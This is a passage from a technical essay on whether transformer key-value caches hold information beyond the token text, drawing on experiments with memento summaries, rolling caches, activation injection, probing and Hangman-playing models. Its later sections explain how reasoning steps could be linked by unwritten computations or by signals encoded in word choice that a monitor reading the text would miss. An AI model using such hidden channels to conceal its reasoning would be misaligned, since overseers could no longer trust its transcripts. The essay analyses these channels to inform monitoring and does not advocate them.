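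Such small errors can alter much of a text by changing which token is chosen when the top two have nearly equal scores. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of the same models on the same hardware in two number formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and task. Of 100 mathematics prompts examined with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, 59 diverged. Where they did, the scores of the two most probable tokens typically differed by about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the BF16 scores were exactly tied. At comparable steps in the prompts that agreed, the typical gap was 5.9.

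The layers accumulated similar rounding error in both groups, so the difference depended on how close the decision was. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny error can determine which one the model picks, much as a random draw would, and the model then continues from a different text. Du and colleagues recalculated the final scores in FP32 whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points. It stopped helping in batches of eight or more, where errors from the layers mattered more.

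So rounding can change an answer without giving the model any knowledge that the text lacks. None of these experiments tested whether a model could learn to detect the rounding pattern, but even if it could, it would be learning about the computer rather than the problem it was solving.

### Summaries written while the reasoning was visible

A rebuild that leaves out tokens can lose far more. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. In their training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a memento about 194. Once the model has finished the memento, the software deletes the block's entries from the cache to save memory. From then on, the model can attend only to the prompt, the mementos and the block it is writing.

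The software keeps the memento's own cache entries, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. To test whether this matters, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-8B-based model a second way. The model still wrote each memento with the block visible, but the software then discarded the whole cache and rebuilt it from the prompt and the mementos alone. The memento's wording was unchanged, but the model computed its new keys and values in a run that never included the block.

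On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 66.1%, averaged over 64 attempts per problem, to 50.8%, averaged over eight. With 240 attempts, chance would typically move the lower score by about three points, so the drop is too large to be a sampling accident. Rounding probably doesn't explain it either, since Lorup's one-pass rebuilds changed many individual answers but left the total almost the same. It is less certain how large the drop would be on other problems.

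The drop doesn't measure exactly how much useful information the entries contained. Mementos had always kept their original entries during the model's training, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar situation. Kontonis and colleagues therefore also tested directly whether the entries contain material from the deleted block.

The researchers took reasoning that the models had written for AIME 2025 problems and inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block. They left the mementos, which did not contain the passcode, unchanged. They then ran the text through the model with the usual deletions, recorded the keys and values at the mementos, and trained a probe, a small separate neural network, to predict the five digits from them. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed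 by memorising whole passcodes.

The probe got between 60% and 70% of the digits right from the entries of the second memento, which the model computed with the passcode in view. The third memento is a harder test, because the software had deleted the second block before the model reached that memento. The probe still recovered 26.7% of the digits with the 8-billion-weight model and 23.0% with a 32-billion-weight model. As a control, Kontonis and colleagues tried the first memento, which comes before the passcode. The probe did no better than chance there, as expected if the signal reflects information moving forward through the text.

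The results by layer also fit this explanation. To reach the third memento, the passcode must first move through attention from the block to a later position, such as the second memento, and then to the third. Each move takes a layer, so the passcode can't affect the third memento's keys and values before layer 3. For the third memento, the probe predicted only 10.8% and 12.8% of the digits correctly in the fourth layer of the two models, compared with 26.5% and 22.4% in the last layer.

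Kontonis and colleagues call this an implicit channel alongside the text of the mementos. Two runs with different passcodes can have the same mementos, word for word, but different cache entries for them, because the full prefixes are different. One run might contain 48213 in its second block and the other 90577. This is consistent with the proof that the tokens determine the cache, since a memento's entries depend on every token up to that point. Deleting some of those tokens afterwards does not change the entries the model has already computed.

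The proof also implies a way to restore the lost accuracy. If the software kept the complete transcript, ran it again and hid each block at the same point as before, it would recover the original memento entries, apart from rounding differences. A person with the complete transcript could likewise read the passcode, which is missing only from the shortened version.

### A cache that keeps only the latest tokens

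Software can also save memory by dropping the oldest cache entry whenever a new one arrives. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested how much information survives from text that has left such a rolling cache. They limited five models to the 512 most recent positions. Each prompt gave a secret code in a sentence such as "The secret code is: ER", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. They compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

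The next test compared the rolling cache with one rebuilt from only the last 512 tokens. When the code had just passed out of those 512 tokens, all five models answered correctly every time with the rolling cache. With the rebuilt cache, they averaged 24.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. The software drops the oldest entry only after it has processed the new token, so at the last step the model could still attend to the code's own entry. One token further back, that entry was gone as well, and any correct answer had to come from later entries that had picked up the code. The models now differed a great deal:

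| Model | Correct answers once the code's own entry was gone |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, both use windowed attention in their standard design. They might have learned to pass information forward as a result, but the five models differ in many other ways, and DeLise and Cromelin do not claim to have shown the cause.

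A second experiment introduced the code with a longer phrase, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", so the code could be the first of the last 512 tokens after the words explaining it had been dropped. Accuracy averaged 95.8% with the rolling cache and 40.2% with the rebuilt one. The code was visible in both cases, but the rolling cache kept the entry that the model had computed with the introduction in view. In the rebuild, the code was an unexplained token followed by filler.

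Information can travel much further than one window. If each position can attend to $W$ positions including itself, a single layer can carry information forward by $W - 1$ positions. The next layer can carry it just as far again, so after $L$ layers the furthest possible reach is

$$L(W - 1)$$

For a window of 512 tokens and 32 layers, that is 16,352 tokens, though this is only the upper limit the design allows. In their hardest test, DeLise and Cromelin told the model at the start that the secret code would be whatever followed a certain marker. They put the marker and code after at least 512 filler tokens, then added enough text to push the code out of the cache too. Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models were close to chance.

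With these models and tasks, a failure doesn't prove that the information had disappeared, since the model may have been unable to use the form it was in. A success shows only that enough survived to choose between four answers. But the successes matter for the comparison with a rebuilt cache. The last 512 tokens contained nothing that identified the code, so no calculation on those tokens alone could have found it reliably, whereas the rolling cache came from a run over the whole prompt.

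As with the mementos, a faithful rebuild would therefore have to start further back. It would need every earlier token that could have influenced the surviving entries, possibly many thousands, and would have to drop old entries on the same schedule as the original run.

### Altered activations

In the experiments with mementos and rolling caches, the complete token sequence still determines everything in the cache. It no longer does if someone changes the activations during the run, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did in the injection experiment described in the first section. They added a concept's vector in layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, and the altered cache carried information about which concept they had added.

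When the researchers gave the model a list of nine concepts, they could often identify the one they had added by reading the answer from the model's later layers. With the most favourable prompt, the readout correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time when it had been added, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". This readout supplied 1.66 bits of information, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts. With the prompt that raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%, the readout supplied 1.05 bits.

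Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on whether the model reported an injected thought, so the result depends on the vector's content, not only on the disturbance. It is less clear how far the model recognises the change as something done to it. The injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the added concept may persist and influence later answers without the model monitoring its own states.

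Both explanations are compatible with the proof. The cache here depends only on the tokens, the weights and the added vector $v$, so rerunning the same tokens with $v$ added in the same layers should reproduce the altered cache. Unlike a rounding difference, the change can carry meaningful content, because the researchers chose a vector that represents a concept.

A rebuilt cache can differ from the original only if someone intervenes, which could also happen outside laboratory demonstrations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed adding vectors to a model's activations to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. If a tester did this for the first part of a conversation and then stopped, the cache entries from that part would stay altered for as long as the software kept them, and a transcript would not show the change.

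### Finding the cause of a difference

When a model behaves differently after a rebuild, the most useful check is to compare the tokens each run processed and find any that the rebuilt run lacked. A log of the final context is not enough for this, because it leaves out tokens that the software later deleted or hid. If the rebuilt run lacked any tokens, the test is to put them back, hide them again at the same points, and see whether the difference goes away.

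If the two runs processed exactly the same tokens, the next step is to check the other conditions of the proof, especially whether anyone changed the activations or edited the cache. If those conditions also hold, rounding is the likely cause of the difference. Lorup's results suggest two ways to confirm this. A rebuild that processes the tokens one at a time on the same software and hardware should match the original exactly. If both runs use FP32, differences in the text should disappear or at least become much rarer.

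A rebuilt cache can also differ from the original in ordinary chat. Qwen3's default format, for example, removes the model's reasoning from the prompt before the next turn. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant recommendation, and the model compares five restaurants in its reasoning and names one in its reply. The reply's original cache entries were computed with the comparison in the context. When the user asks a follow-up question, the software has to recompute those entries without the comparison, so they will be different even though the reply's wording has not changed.

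## In what sense does the cache hold no extra information?

The cache holds no extra information for a reader who has the full prefix and the weights and can calculate without limit. Such a reader could work out every entry, so looking at the cache would not reduce their uncertainty. Information, in the theory Claude Shannon founded in 1948, is a reduction in uncertainty. Real readers have limited time and computing power, and a cache can give them results they could not have worked out themselves. People who call caches "richer" than text often have in mind a reader with these limits, or one who never saw the text.

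### The claim in bits

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a token equally likely to be any of 128,000 has about 17 bits, and a quantity whose value is certain has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$.

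Write $T$ for the full prefix, $W$ for the weights and $C$ for the cache. Let $Y$ be any fact we would like to know, such as the answer to a sum or the user's age. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; C \mid T, W) = H(Y \mid T, W) - H(Y \mid C, T, W)$$

is the amount by which the cache reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ of someone who already has the tokens and the weights. The measure is symmetric, so we can swap $Y$ and $C$:

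$$I(Y; C \mid T, W) = H(C \mid T, W) - H(C \mid Y, T, W)$$

The layer-by-layer proof showed that the cache is a function of the tokens and the weights. Once we fix both, only one cache is possible, so $H(C \mid T, W) = 0$. Learning $Y$ as well cannot raise the average uncertainty, and entropy is never negative, so the last term is also 0. Therefore

$$I(Y; C \mid T, W) = 0 \quad \text{for every fact } Y$$

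The result holds under the same conditions as the proof, with rounding set aside.

Suppose the two-token toy model receives either "B" or "A B", each half the time. Someone who knows only that the latest token is B can get 1 bit of information from B's second-layer entry, which shows whether A came before it. Someone who already knows the whole sequence gets no information from that entry.

The five-digit passcode in the MEMENTO experiment is a larger example of the same case. Its entropy is 16.6 bits, and the summaries' cache entries reduce that uncertainty only for a reader who lacks the complete transcript. $T$ must therefore be the full prefix, not just the text that remains at the end.

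The weights matter just as much. Imagine that a company trains two versions of a model, one to give the code word "heron" and the other "otter", and tosses a coin to decide which to release. The prompt "The code word is" doesn't reveal which version was released, but the cache may well reveal it, because the two sets of weights produce different entries. The cache can therefore supply a full bit of information to someone who has the prompt but doesn't know which version is running. Someone who has the weights could find out by running the prompt, without seeing the original cache.

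In general, a reader who lacks the weights can learn from the cache at most what the weights would have revealed:

$$I(Y; C \mid T) \le I(Y; W \mid T)$$

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, the result of a calculation on some data cannot contain more information about anything else than the data does. When the tokens are fixed, the cache is the result of a calculation on the weights.

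### The same argument in probing research

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used the data-processing inequality to question a popular way of studying language models. Researchers trained probes on the vectors from BERT, an early Google model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector reflecting its context. If a probe could tell from the vector for "love" whether the word was a noun or a verb, they might conclude that BERT had learned some grammar.

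The objection is that BERT's vectors are a deterministic function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, in a certain sense, probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded at all. They treat BERT as a fixed function throughout, so they are implicitly conditioning on its weights.

They also drew a practical lesson about the choice of probe. Let $G$ be the grammatical label and $R$ the vector. A probe gives the bound

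$$I(G; R) \ge H(G) - H_q(G \mid R)$$

where $H_q(G \mid R)$ is the average surprise of the probe at the correct label, measured in bits. A poor probe is surprised often and gives a low estimate. On this view researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, although common practice favoured simple ones for fear that a complex probe would learn the task by itself.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors in eleven languages with a control that represented each word without its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five languages. For the grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in every language, but never by more than 12%. They interpreted such gaps as measurements of how much a word's context matters to the task, since the context was already in the sentence before BERT processed it.

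If the vectors hold no new information, it is odd that so many programs work better with them than with raw text. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle when they call for a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

### Does the cache hold less than the text?

The data-processing inequality implies only that the vectors hold no more information than the sentence. To show that they hold no less, Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two different sentences, and no two positions, share a vector. Under this assumption, the vectors identify the sentence, so someone could in principle invert BERT to recover the sentence.

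For a whole key-value cache, the converse needs very little. In the usual modern design, a first-layer value depends only on the token at its own position, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 128,000 possible first-layer value vectors. If they are all different, anyone with the weights can compute the list once and read the text off the first layer by looking up each entry. (The method fails for tokens that have identical embeddings.) With that condition the cache and the tokens determine each other, and

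$$I(Y; C \mid W) = I(Y; T \mid W)$$

The assumption in the BERT paper is stronger, because it requires a single vector to identify the entire sentence. Pimentel and colleagues call it mild, arguing that two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many points in the space of vectors. This argument works if the vectors fall as though drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The difference in size isn't enough by itself, since a function could still send every sentence to the same point.

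In the toy model, different sequences can produce the same cache entry. With equal attention and no position information, the last A in both "A B A" and "B A A" attends to two As and one B. Its second-layer entry is (1.67, 0.33) in both cases, so we cannot recover the order of the earlier tokens from that entry alone. We can still read each full sequence from the first-layer entries.

We chose the toy model's weights by hand, and randomly chosen weights would rarely behave like this. If the functions in the network are smooth enough (real-analytic), the weight settings that give two different prompts the same final vector either fill the whole space of weights or have zero volume in it. If even one setting gives the two prompts different vectors, the set has zero volume. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many sets of zero volume still have zero volume together.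 So if every pair has a setting that separates it, random initial weights almost surely give every prompt a different final vector. To extend this to a trained model, we also have to assume that training doesn't move the weights into one of these zero-volume sets.

This assumes exact real numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the limits of computer arithmetic. With those limits, the claim must fail for a single vector once prompts are long enough. The largest Llama 3.1 model has a residual stream of 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 262,144 bits, enough to distinguish all possible sequences of about 15,400 tokens. Beyond that length, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. The whole cache avoids this problem because it grows with the text.

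Even when a vector identifies its prompt, the vectors for two different prompts may differ only slightly. An earlier token with an attention weight of 0.01 contributes only a hundredth of its value vector to the average. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover that token in exact arithmetic, but an ordinary program that has to learn how from examples may fail.

### Information that a reader can use

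Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an army's encrypted messages, intercepted by an enemy. The messages contain a great deal of information about the army's plans by Shannon's measure, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to an enemy who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account.

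They describe the reader by a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, called a predictive family. Each function $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best function available:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

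The usable information from $X$ about $Y$ is the reduction compared with having no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be able to ignore the input, so the measure is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can still be negative for a single input, when that input misleads a reader who would have guessed better without it.

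Take a text that contains the number 8,633. Its prime factors are 89 and 97, so the text determines them, though it doesn't state them. Suppose the number is the product of one of 1,024 equally likely pairs of primes, which makes the uncertainty about the pair 10 bits. Our weak reader can spread its guess evenly over all 1,024 pairs or copy a pair that the input states outright, but it cannot divide. Now compare the number alone with the number plus a vector that states the two factors:

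| Input | Shannon information about the factors | Usable information for the weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| The number 8,633 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| The number and a vector stating 89 and 97 | 10 bits | 10 bits |

The vector adds no information by Shannon's measure, but it gives this reader all 10 bits. (The option to ignore the input also gives the reader functions that always name one fixed pair, but these don't help because assigning zero probability to the true pair makes the surprise infinite.) A stronger reader who can divide gets all 10 bits with or without the vector.

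The measure also depends on direction. Multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,633, and Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A reader with limited computing power can therefore learn far more about the product from the factors than about the factors from the product. Mutual information, by contrast, is the same in both directions.

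Xu and colleagues write that usable information violates the data-processing inequality, since a calculation such as decryption can create it. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure and says there is no violation, because a useful feature only makes existing information easier to use. The two statements agree on the facts, which are that Shannon information obeys the inequality and usable information need not.

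This also changes the role of the probe. Pimentel and colleagues treat a weak probe as a poor instrument for measuring mutual information, whereas in Xu and colleagues' framework the probe's limits help define the quantity being measured. When a linear probe finds something in a model's activations, the result shows what a linear reader can use there, and a stronger probe would measure a different quantity.

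Whether a cache adds usable information therefore depends on what computation uses it. A model's computation at one new position passes through the layers once and could not also redo the work of 10,000 earlier positions, so the stored keys and values are extremely useful to it. The whole model, if allowed to run on the full prefix, can rebuild the cache and then do whatever it would have done with the original, so the cache saves it time but adds no usable information.

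### A reader that had to derive the keys and values

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the factoring example in *When Hidden States Drift*. They studied speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model, in this case Qwen3-8B, by having a small draft model propose the next several tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. A draft model with only two layers can do little processing of its input, so the form in which it receives the large model's results matters.

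One version of the draft model received keys and values from three of the large model's layers. Another received hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes to the next) and had to convert them into keys and values with a projection learned in training. This conversion is simple with the large model's own key and value matrices. The first version averaged 2.23 tokens per check, and the second averaged 2.04. Each figure includes one token from the large model itself, so the draft models contributed 1.23 and 1.04.

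The gap in acceptance rates widened further ahead, from 59.4% versus 55.8% for the first proposed token to 46.3% versus 38.8% for the seventh. This is a clean comparison of the same information in different forms only if the hidden states came from the layers just beneath those keys and values, because other layers can hold different intermediate results.

Caches do not always serve a draft model better than hidden states. A standard one-layer model that reads hidden states, with no restriction on how it uses them, reached 2.37 tokens per check, more than even a four-layer model that read only keys and values (2.34). Liu and colleagues then combined the two sources and reached 2.54. When they repeated the comparison with four times as much training data and a search over several candidate continuations, the gap shrank, with the combination reaching 5.04 and the standard model 5.01. The search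 probably hid part of the difference, but they also suggest that the better-trained standard model had learned to recover from the hidden states some of what the cache had been supplying.

### Are caches richer than text?

Several recent papers say that caches or hidden states carry more than text does. They mean at least three different things by it.

Liu (2026) compares the density of tokens and hidden states in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of systems in which AI agents exchange internal states instead of messages. A token carries about 15 bits by Liu's estimate, while a hidden state of 4,096 or more numbers has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. Liu adds that a longer message can carry more, and that the practical worry is what a message of limited length leaves out. But raw capacity is only an upper limit on what a vector could hold. If an agent has read a single token from a vocabulary of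 128,000, its hidden state can take at most 128,000 different values, so it holds at most about 17 bits, however many numbers it contains.

Someone with the full prefix and the weights can run the model again and recover the alternatives to a sampled token, along with their probabilities. The survey's further claim that sampling destroys the model's record of these holds for a reader who has only the sampled token, such as the word "dog".

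Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *KV-PRM* and offer a proof. They built a process reward model, which scores partly finished reasoning so that a search can abandon weak attempts. Existing process reward models reprocess the whole text of each attempt. Theirs adds a single question mark to the end of the cache the generating model has already built, and they train a small adapter to turn the result into a score.

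Their proof assumes that each hidden vector of width $d$ combines $d$ independent meanings, each of which is present, absent or present in negative form. That gives $3^d$ possible vectors per position and $3^{dL}$ for a text of length $L$. To label them all with tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, one would need at least

$$m' \ge \frac{dL\,\log 3}{\log|\mathcal{V}|}$$

tokens. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 128,000 tokens, this comes to about 380 tokens of text for every position in the cache.

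The counting is correct, but a lossless description only has to distinguish the caches that the model can actually produce. There are $|\mathcal{V}|^L$ texts of length $L$, and each gives one cache, so the $L$ tokens of the original text losslessly describe its cache for anyone with the weights.

The cache and the text hold the same amount of information about any fact, because each is a function of the other. Kuang and colleagues also argue from the data-processing inequality that the cache holds at least as much information as the text, since the text is a function of the cache. They add that the cache usually holds more, because many hidden vectors lead to the same next token. But two hidden vectors can differ in an ordinary run only if the earlier tokens differed, and those tokens are in the text as well. The training procedure in *KV-PRM* shows that the cache is a function of the text,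 since its first step is to compute the cache by running the model on the text.

The experiments measure how quickly a scorer can work from the cache, not whether the cache holds extra information. At 4,096 tokens with Qwen3-8B, computing one score took 4.6 milliseconds from the cache and 172 milliseconds from the text. Accuracy hardly changed. Across eight search settings on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models, the cache-based scorer had the higher average in seven, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, and trailed by 0.1 points in the other. Much of that advantage comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, where one extra solution adds 3.3 points. With the smallest model on school mathematics, the text-based scorer led by 3.0 points in one setting.

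Other results in the paper show that some scorers can use less of the information than others, even when it is the same in principle. A scorer that read only the last layer's final vector used about as much compute as the cache-based one, but did worse in all nine settings where Kuang and colleagues compared them, by up to 3.8 points. When a scorer from a different model family read the cache through a trained converter, it scored 2.1 to 4.6 points below the native scorer in two of the three search methods.

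Agents that exchange caches bring in a third meaning of "richer", because the receiver may never have seen the sender's text. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, isolated this with two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The sender read a passage that contained the answer to a question. The receiver got the same passage with the answer blanked out, and could also attend to the sender's cache. They scored 200 questions:

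| What the receiver had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The blanked passage only | 18% |
| The blanked passage and the sender's cache, without training | 55.5% |
| The same, with a small trained adapter | 69.5% |
| The blanked passage and a cache that the sender built from the blanked passage, with the adapter | 20% |
| The full passage as text | 66.5% |

The cache helped because it came from a passage that the receiver lacked. When the answer was also blanked out of the sender's passage, the cache barely helped. The receiver did about as well when it read the full passage itself, since the difference between 69.5% and 66.5% is well within chance for 200 questions. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel that also found internal channels performed as well as text but never better.

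In the notation used above, the sender's cache has positive mutual information with the answer given the receiver's tokens, and none given the sender's tokens and weights. The receiver may still be unable to use that information. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sender from another family, GPT-Neo-1.3B, which had read the same full passages. Its best adapter reached 8%, no better than the 8.5% the same adapter scored with a cache from the blanked passage.

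### Redundant as information, and still the route

Levy and colleagues describe the tokens as the only thing that passes from one cycle of generation to the next. A common reply is that earlier calculations also pass forward, including results the model never wrote down, because attention lets a new position use the keys and values of earlier ones. Both are right, because the first claim is about information and the second is about causes.

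A light switch shows the difference. If the circuit is intact, you can tell from the switch's position whether current is flowing, so measuring the current gives you no more information about the lamp. But the switch controls the lamp through the wire, so cutting the wire makes the lamp go out.

Mutual information cannot show whether the model's calculation uses the cache or the older tokens. If we know the tokens and the weights, also knowing the cache doesn't reduce our uncertainty about what the model will write. The older tokens don't reduce it either once we know the cache, the new token and the weights, because the formula for one step of generation doesn't contain them. To find out which the calculation uses, someone has to change one and leave the other alone.

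Experimenters have changed the cache while keeping the tokens the same. In Lorup's cache transplants, the text followed the transplanted cache in every case where the two runs had diverged. Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar keys that the same model had produced for other texts, and the receiver's accuracy fell from 18% to zero. If a program instead overwrites its saved list of old tokens but keeps the cache, the next step is the same, because the model doesn't use that list.

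Software without a cache needs the list of tokens, but the new position still depends on the earlier ones through the recomputed keys and values. Levy and colleagues' description applies to what must be stored between steps, while the reply applies to the computation within each step.

The cache omits the feed-forward networks' intermediate activations, and the top layer's output can influence later positions only through the token that the software picks. Results from lower layers can reach later positions through the cache if they affect a key or a value.

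Suppose a model reads the number 8,633 and, in its middle layers at that position, works out the factors 89 and 97 without writing them down. A value vector in a higher layer could then carry the factors, and a later position could retrieve them for the next line of reasoning. If the software deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the text, the model would factor the number again at the same position, and the later line would depend on the result as before.

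## Can one reasoning step depend on another in a way the text does not show?

One reasoning step can depend on another in a way the text does not show. For example, a model might factor 8,633 without writing the factors down, then use them in a later line. It is less obvious where such links can lie. According to one argument, they all lie in the wording, because the cache adds no information to the tokens and weights.

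At least three different things could connect two steps without appearing in the text:

- An unwritten choice. The model picks one of several options that the tokens leave open, keeps the pick in its cache, and acts on it later.
- A signal in the wording. The tokens record something in a form that people miss. A model might write "so" when it favours answer A and "therefore" when it favours answer B.
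- An unwritten computation. The model works something out from the visible tokens, and later positions use the result.

The proof that identical tokens rebuild the same cache rules out only a dependence on a choice that no token records. Suppose a model could pick "cat" or "dog" at random and keep its pick only in the cache. Two runs with the same tokens would then sometimes have different caches, which cannot happen in an ordinary run, rounding aside. So if a choice could have gone either way and still affects later steps, the tokens must record it, either openly or in an encoded form.

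A reasoning step can depend on a computation that the text does not show. Suppose a model writes "Five people attend the meeting" at step 3 and "So there are ten handshakes" at step 7. It may have worked out the number of pairs, 5 × 4 / 2 = 10, while processing step 3, and retrieved the result at step 7. A reader can't see that this happened, even though the wording of step 3 hides no coded message. Rebuilding the cache from the same tokens would repeat the computation, so the new cache would also contain the ten, as with the factors of 8,633.

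The tokens determine the ten, so as a matter of information it is still "in the words", but that description would mislead someone monitoring the model. Searching step 3 for strange word choices would turn up nothing, and rewriting it as "The meeting has five attendees" would probably leave the link intact. In the other example, by contrast, swapping "so" and "therefore" would break the code.

The proof therefore does not rule out the concern that a model's answer may in effect be fixed by the third step. If the model computed the answer from the question and its first three steps, the same tokens will always produce the same answer, even if the wording contains no hidden information.

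### Secrets in guessing games

Guessing games can test for unwritten choices, because one player has to choose something and keep it secret. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a game of twenty questions in which the user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. They argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a web version of the game that teachers can use to show students this effect.

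The proof explains the changing answer. Regenerating a reply leaves every earlier token in place, so the cache before the reply is the same and only the random draw differs. Suppose the model names a teapot in 60% of regenerations and a kettle in 40%. The transcript and the weights then leave both answers open, and the cache holds no further fact about which one the model "had in mind". (It could have worked out one object and then reported it unreliably, but in that case it would work out the same object every time.)

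In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues mention two ways around the problem, both of which put the chatbot's choice of object into tokens. The chatbot could name the object in a monologue that the user doesn't see, or encode it in the visible dialogue.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied the problem more formally. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. If $H$ is the public conversation so far and $x$ is the player's next guess, a model that sees only the public conversation draws its reply $y$ from

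$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H, x)$$

Suppose the board shows three blanks, the only possible words are "cat" and "dog", and the player guesses A. The correct reply is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "dog". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of saying yes is the same too, and it cannot be certain to reply correctly in both. If it says yes half the time, it is choosing between the words when it replies. The reply then records part of that choice, since "no" rules out "cat" from then on.

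### What happened when models hosted Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models that reason before they reply, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A simple program spent four turns guessing letters in the model's secret word. The researchers then copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, drawn from five candidates that all fitted the board. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

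The researchers ran 50 games for each model and memory design. In the basic design, the software discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every turn, as many chat services do. Four other designs each added an existing memory system that stores and retrieves material from the conversation. Another kept all the hidden reasoning. They also built agents with private notes, which the user never sees but the software puts back into the prompt at each turn. In some of these agents the model decided when to edit the notes, and in others a fixed routine updated them after every reply.

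| What the model could use in later turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of the four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All earlier hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model decides | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

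The designs that worked gave the model a record of the secret word in tokens hidden from the user, which Baldelli and colleagues call private working memory. One agent's notes listed the secret as "puzzle", along with the lives left and the letters guessed so far. These notes usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full hidden reasoning needed. The existing memory systems had no record of the secret because they mostly stored what the player had said, such as a guess of the letter "h".

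The low scores in the first row therefore come from lost tokens. A model may well have named a word in its reasoning on the first turn, but the software then removed that reasoning, so the next reply started from a shorter text. The researchers saw an example in November 2025, when they tried commercial chatbots by hand. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning on the first turn gave the secret word as "GALAXY", and the chatbot printed six blanks. When the user guessed the letter A, its new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it replied that there was no A. The six blanks had stayed in the conversation, and the new word also had six letters.

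The results of the study's second task were less clear. The model played a patient with a secret illness while a program asked about symptoms. Notes rewritten every turn raised consistency from 26% to 96% for GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 12% to 18% for Qwen3 32B, which often gave the illness away. Mem0, an existing memory system, reached 50% with GPT-OSS 120B, nearly twice the score without it, although Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the existing memory systems did no better than the public conversation alone. Scores based on 50 games also vary considerably. When the researchers repeated Hangman with GPT-OSS 120B and branched at different turns, keeping the hidden reasoning gave between 94% and 100%, compared with 82% in the main test.

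### Could a model always settle on the same word?

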